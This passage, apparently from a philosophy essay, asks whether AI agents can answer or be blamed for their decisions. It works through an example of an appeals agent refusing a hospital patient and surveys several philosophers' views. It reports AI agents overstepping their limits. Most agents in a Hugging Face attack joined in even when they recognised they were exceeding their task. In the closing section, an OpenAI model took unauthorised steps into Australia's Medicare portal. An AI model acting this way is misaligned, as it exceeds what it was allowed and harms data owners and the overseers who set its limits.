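| The character, a "fair and careful decision-maker" | Set the manner in which the model handled the file | Continues in the new model, under new instructions |
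| The system with its memory | Combined the model, instructions, tools and records | Still at work, with the old records and a new model |

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller distinguish whether someone was blameworthy for an action at the time from whether she can be punished for it later. Her survival matters only to the second question. The claimant can likewise ask what made the decision and, separately, what can answer for it now.

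The weights are a poor answer to both questions. They do nothing until a program runs them, and the same weights might be writing recipes for one customer while refusing appeals for another. In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, most of the agents studied joined in and a few held back, though they ran largely the same model. If the weights owned what the agents did, they would own both the attack and the refusals to take part. But if the agent repeatedly turned down hospital patients, the weights would be a sensible place to look for that leaning, so they matter more for attributability than for answerability.

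The running copy is the best candidate for what made the decision, because it had access to the discharge letter and set it aside. But it can't answer questions a month later. Engineers who had kept the old model could load the same file and notes and question a new copy. They could also start two, and one might defend the refusal while the other withdrew it. Neither would have a better claim to speak for the original. The original copy would also have been a poor owner of the decision by Fischer and Ravizza's standard, since it ended before the letter it wrote had any effect and so could have no evidence of what that letter did.

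The character a model plays lasts longer, but it's more like a job than the person who does it. When a clerk retires, his successor takes over his title and the duty to deal with complaints, but nobody blames her for his decisions. A new model playing the "fair and careful decision-maker" might never have refused the appeal.

That leaves the system together with its memory. It can find the ruling in its records, see which facts the old model relied on, and defend or withdraw the decision. Its records could also include what happened after earlier refusals, which would give it the evidence the ownership condition requires. But the new model may only be reading another model's notes. If it writes "I refused your appeal because you had eleven days", it may be no more the author of that refusal than an official who has taken over the file.

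Institutions manage a similar problem. A court can overrule its own decision from fifty years ago, even after all the judges who made it have died, because its later judges treat earlier rulings as binding until they find good reason to depart from them. The appeals system could treat its old rulings the same way.

Gudmunsen points out a limit to the comparison in discussing groups as agents. A trade union can respond to moral reasons because its members can, and a union made up entirely of psychopaths could not respond in the same way. The appeals system has no such members, so its sensitivity to reasons has to come from whichever model it uses. If the new model were worse than the old one at recognising a good excuse, the system would keep its commitments after the update but become less able to tell when it ought to give one up.

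## Calling an artificial agent to account

Suppose the hospital patient asks a human clerk why he refused her appeal. He replies that she had eleven free days before the ambulance came. She objects that the rules gave her thirty days and that she couldn't have known she would fall ill. He must then defend or withdraw the refusal. If he was wrong, she may blame him, he may apologise and reopen her case, and the department may discipline him.

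An artificial agent with access to its old rulings could produce the words for most of this exchange. Some philosophers think it would still fail as soon as it answered her, because nothing it writes counts as a claim. Others think it could take part until she blamed it.

### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine called to account can't answer. They start from the common view that machines can't be morally responsible for what they do, and add Brandom's view that to assert something is to take responsibility for defending it. They conclude that machines can't assert anything. On their view, if the appeals agent writes "You had eleven free days", it has made no claim, and the sentence by itself gives nobody a reason to believe or do anything.

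Brandom gives the example of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. Someone who knows the parrot is reliable can infer that something red is nearby, as she could from a light sensor, but she is relying only on a correlation between the squawk and red things. If a person tells her that something is red, she can use his claim in her own reasoning, and he has to defend it if she challenges it.

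Sparrow and Flenady think people overlook this gap because someone has usually vouched for a machine before others rely on it. The person who vouches turns the machine's output into a claim by agreeing to answer for it. She may not need to understand how the machine works if she has watched it perform well and her peers trust her judgement. But she can't pass her responsibility to the machine. An official who tells the claimant "The system said so" is excusing himself rather than justifying the refusal. It may also be unjust to hold him responsible for outputs he couldn't check.

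This explains what is missing from the claimant's letter. No official read it before it went out, so perhaps nobody has yet told her why she lost. The argument is less convincing about evidence. Sparrow and Flenady say that a machine's outputs are worthless as evidence unless a person vouches for them, but also accept that we can learn from a reliable parrot. A hiker who has tested her thermometer in ice and boiling water has good reason to trust its readings. They could reply that she vouches for it herself, but vouching would then be little more than having evidence that it works.

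It is also doubtful that a machine must be open to punishment before it can make a claim. Sparrow and Flenady argue from remorse and punishment that machines are not responsible. They think we can speak of remorse only where we could tell real remorse from pretence, which we do by looking at faces and bodies and listening to voices. They ask what it would mean for something like a filing cabinet to feel remorse.

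But Brandom's practice requires speakers to defend or withdraw their claims, and an agent might do that without feeling remorse. If Shoemaker is right that answerability and accountability can occur separately, a machine might be answerable without being accountable. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that we also blame people for careless claims, and sometimes punish professionals for them. They add that their argument works with any other explanation of why machines aren't responsible, but that explanation would have to rule out answerability too.

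They also use Brandom's example of a two-year-old who says the house is on fire but doesn't try to leave. She doesn't grasp what her words commit her to. Similarly, they say, ChatGPT can report that red things aren't green but can't stop at a red light. This comparison works less well for systems with tools. The appeals agent would be like the child if it wrote "I have reopened your case" and did nothing, but it is also able to reopen the case.

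### Which kinds of responsibility might fit

*Artificial Moral Responsibility* (Tigard, 2021) argues that we can hold machines responsible in some ways but not in others. It adopts Shoemaker's division of responsibility, which separates answerability from accountability, as *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021) explains. If the appeals agent has no regard for the claimant, it might then be answerable for its judgement about the eleven days but not accountable for it. Tigard's follow-up, *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (2021), says that AI is too unlike us to have the same sorts of responsibility as people, but that our moral practices can adapt to include it.

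In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) cite Tigard's point that we already have ways to deal with dogs that bite. We can likewise demand that AI systems do better in future. But an owner who trains a dog isn't asking it for reasons, and the dog can't dispute the training. If developers retrained the appeals agent after a complaint, later claimants might get fairer decisions, but this claimant would still have no reply to her objection. Retraining alone seems closer to repairing the agent than to holding it answerable.

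Vallor and Vierkant raise a different objection, that our practices of holding people responsible work because people are vulnerable to one another. A clerk may feel ashamed when the claimant blames him, which gives him a reason to listen. Software lacks the experiences that would make it vulnerable in this way. They think the bigger problem is that the people behind the software are often out of reach too. If a developer, a supplier and a policy team each contributed a little to the refusal, perhaps none of them will ever have to face her.

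Vulnerability may be how people learn to take objections seriously, but it isn't obviously part of taking them seriously. A clerk who feels ashamed may become defensive and stop listening, while an artificial agent might reliably reopen cases when someone gives it a good reason. Vallor and Vierkant's objection is stronger against the idea that a machine could be accountable, since people who blame someone normally expect more from them than a correction.

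### Corporations and their members

Companies have no feelings of their own, but we blame them and courts fine them. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and the philosopher Philip Pettit gave three conditions for holding an agent responsible, whether it is a person or a group. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, applies them to AI:

- **Normative significance:** the agent faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
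- **Judgmental capacity:** it has the understanding and evidence it needs to judge its options morally.
- **Relevant control:** it has the control it needs to choose between them.

The appeals agent meets the first condition, because refusing a sick woman's appeal can be unjust. Its capacity for moral judgement is less certain, since language models are better at listing relevant considerations than at weighing them.

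Dai doubts that language models have enough control, because a model can write that one action is better than another without doing the better one. This is a good point about a chatbot, but the appeals agent's decision takes effect when its letter goes out. It is harder to tell whether the agent would withhold a refusal it judged unfair. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that they were exceeding their task but carried on.

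Dai also argues that a model could be responsible only for individual pieces of text, not for wider patterns of harm. A system that kept a record of its rulings could at least look for such patterns. Finally, Dai doubts that we could impose any real penalty on a model. That is a problem for anyone who wants to sanction it, but being open to penalties isn't one of List and Pettit's conditions.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List tentatively defends the view that AI systems, like corporations, might qualify as responsible moral agents. According to Gogoshin, List thinks compliance departments and ethics committees can give a corporation the capacity for moral judgement, and that an AI system could have something equivalent. An obvious objection is that these departments and committees consist of people.

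List and Pettit's work on group decisions provides part of a reply. Suppose three officials decide the hospital patient's appeal together. They agree to excuse the delay only if all three grounds in the table hold, and they vote on each ground separately.

| Question | Official A | Official B | Official C | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was she unable to appeal from the ward? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
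| Did she lack a fair chance before she fell ill? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did she appeal promptly after her discharge? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Should we excuse the delay? | No | No | No | Yes |

Each ground passes by two votes to one, so the panel accepts an appeal that every official would have refused alone. To explain the decision, each official would have to defend it as the panel's, using the panel's votes, because his own opinion alone would not explain it. A group can therefore hold a position that none of its members holds, which is part of the case for treating it as an agent in its own right.

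But this doesn't show that a group could be responsible without any people in it. Like the trade union that Gudmunsen discusses, the panel gets its sensitivity to reasons from its members. If a court fines the department, people are also the ones who have a reason to change how it works. Corporations show only that a responsible agent doesn't need a single mind or a body.

### Blame and punishment without suffering

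Sparrow and Flenady distinguish punishment from rehabilitation because punishment is linked to suffering. They conclude that machines are fit targets of punishment only if they can suffer, and that no behaviour could establish that they suffer. On this view, the department could delete the appeals agent but couldn't punish it.

This matters less if blame and punishment are valuable for what they achieve. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) surveys several views of their purpose. Dennett defends punishment because the threat of it deters people who are even roughly rational. McGeer thinks blame makes people more sensitive to moral reasons. Miranda Fricker thinks it aims to make wrongdoers feel remorse and so understand what they did. Angela Smith sees blame as a protest against the moral claim implicit in someone's conduct, and thinks it can seek acknowledgement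 from the wider community as well as the wrongdoer.

If the appeals agent can't feel remorse, blaming it can't achieve Fricker's aim. But the claimant's protest could succeed if other people came to agree that the department should not treat patients this way. Deterrence would require the agent to change its decisions because it expected a penalty. Engineers could test for this by telling it that tribunals would review its refusals. Even if its decisions changed, the agent might only have learned to avoid reviews.

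In her 2021 paper, Gogoshin argues that the same is true of people. In her example, a man promises to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to watch the end of a match. His friend's resentment hurts him, so he may keep his next promise. But breaking the promise was wrong whether or not his friend resented it, and he may have learned only to avoid resentment. She thinks blame and praise directly shape behaviour, not the motives behind it. If society requires only reliable behaviour, a robot that reliably follows moral rules can be responsible too, though it would not be morally autonomous.

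This explains how blame can work on people who don't care about morality. However, when we hold people responsible, we also ask about their motives, as Strawson's account of excuses showed. Gogoshin can reply that we only infer motives from behaviour. But we are still trying to find out about motives, and we wouldn't call a lift morally responsible just because it always stopped at the right floor.

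If only the effects matter, the department can retrain the appeals agent and check whether it treats hospital patients better. Retraining need not hurt the agent, and blame adds nothing unless it helps bring about that improvement. A fine might do more good if the department or the developer had to pay it.

By 2024 Gogoshin was also questioning the value of blame between people. She cites the philosopher Bruce Waller's account of Toyota, where assembly-line workers once hid their mistakes because managers fired people for them. Later the company welcomed reports of problems and looked for their deeper causes, and its cars improved. Waller says air traffic control had a similar experience. These cases suggest that a company that fears blame may keep quiet about what its agents have done. But two cases chosen by a critic of blame can't show that we could do without it, especially where someone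 meant harm.

People blame machines whether or not machines can answer for what they do. In a 2012 experiment by Peter Kahn and colleagues, forty undergraduates played a scavenger hunt for a $20 prize with a humanoid robot called Robovie. The robot miscounted what they had found and denied them the prize. Sixty-five per cent held it morally accountable to some degree, less than they would a person but more than they would a vending machine. The study was small, and the robot was far simpler than current systems.

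In 2021 Gabriel Lima and colleagues reported two studies with more than 3,000 participants. People wanted to punish automated agents for causing harm, but they did not think the agents had mental states or expect the punishment to deter anyone or satisfy a desire for retribution. They were also unwilling to let the agents own assets, and an agent without assets cannot pay a fine. Gogoshin cites other research suggesting that people see human behaviour as chosen for reasons and computer behaviour as merely caused. People's urge to blame a machine is therefore weak evidence that blaming it is fair.

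### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". As Vallor and Vierkant explain, he was concerned with machines that learn and act with little supervision, so that even their makers can't fully predict what they will do. If such a machine causes harm that nobody could have foreseen or prevented, it seems unfair to blame its makers or operators. The machine isn't an appropriate target of blame either, so nobody is left to hold responsible.

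Critics reply that whoever used an unpredictable machine is responsible for using it. Others object that this would stop us from using machines that do more good than harm overall. In the appeals office, perhaps nobody predicted this particular refusal, but anyone could have predicted that an unsupervised system would wrongly refuse some people. The department could have had an official read each refusal. There is a gap in responsibility only if the department took reasonable care; otherwise, it is to blame.

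Some philosophers want people to take responsibility voluntarily. Maximilian Kiener suggests that those who develop or use an AI system could take on a duty to explain what it did, apologise and prevent similar harm. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for what military robots do. List would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it was designed to be moral or if an agreement transferred liability to someone else. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that requiring AI to be moral is too demanding. It adds that a transfer agreement can fill the responsibility gap only if there are independent grounds for holding the group that accepts liability responsible.

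Calling a machine responsible need not excuse its makers, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount that people have to divide. If a manager orders a clerk to refuse every hospital patient and the clerk does so willingly, both can be fully to blame. Likewise, the department would not be innocent just because its agent was also responsible. We can therefore blame the people who designed, commissioned or failed to supervise an algorithm, as Véliz insists we should, without agreeing with her that the algorithm is a tool. In practice, though, blaming the agent is an easy way for the department to protect itself, because the agent has no money or career to lose.

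### OpenAI at the Australian hearing

In June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics on a portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, the model's task was to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in communities in the state of Victoria. It had trouble finding the information and took steps nobody had authorised. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI learned of the access in August but didn't tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a public address.

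On 6 October the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so wanted to contact technical counterparts. He didn't defend either reason, but apologised and said OpenAI would now notify those affected even before it fully understood a breach. It had already told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours.

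Kwon gave reasons, conceded that they weren't good enough, apologised and promised to do better. But his reasons were for what people at OpenAI had done after the breach. He called the breach itself accidental and said it should not have happened, but he didn't give the model's reasons for entering the portal. Records of what the model did and wrote might help to explain its behaviour, but the model couldn't have apologised on the company's behalf or changed how the company reports breaches.

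OpenAI also said that its model had not accessed personal health records. In Sparrow and Flenady's terms, the company was vouching for a claim about the model, and Australians can hold the company to account if that claim turns out to be false.

They could question OpenAI only because they knew about the breach. Kwon agreed that it might have gone undiscovered if the company had not emailed the agency that runs Medicare. In November the Australian government announced plans to make AI companies report such incidents and to create a regulator that could impose significant penalties (Reuters, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).

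Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that a government review also suggested a new criminal offence. A company would commit it if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not need to show that the model was a moral agent or could suffer, because the company would be answering for its own failure to take precautions. But if the company had taken reasonable steps and its model still caused harm, the offence would not apply, and Matthias's gap would remain.
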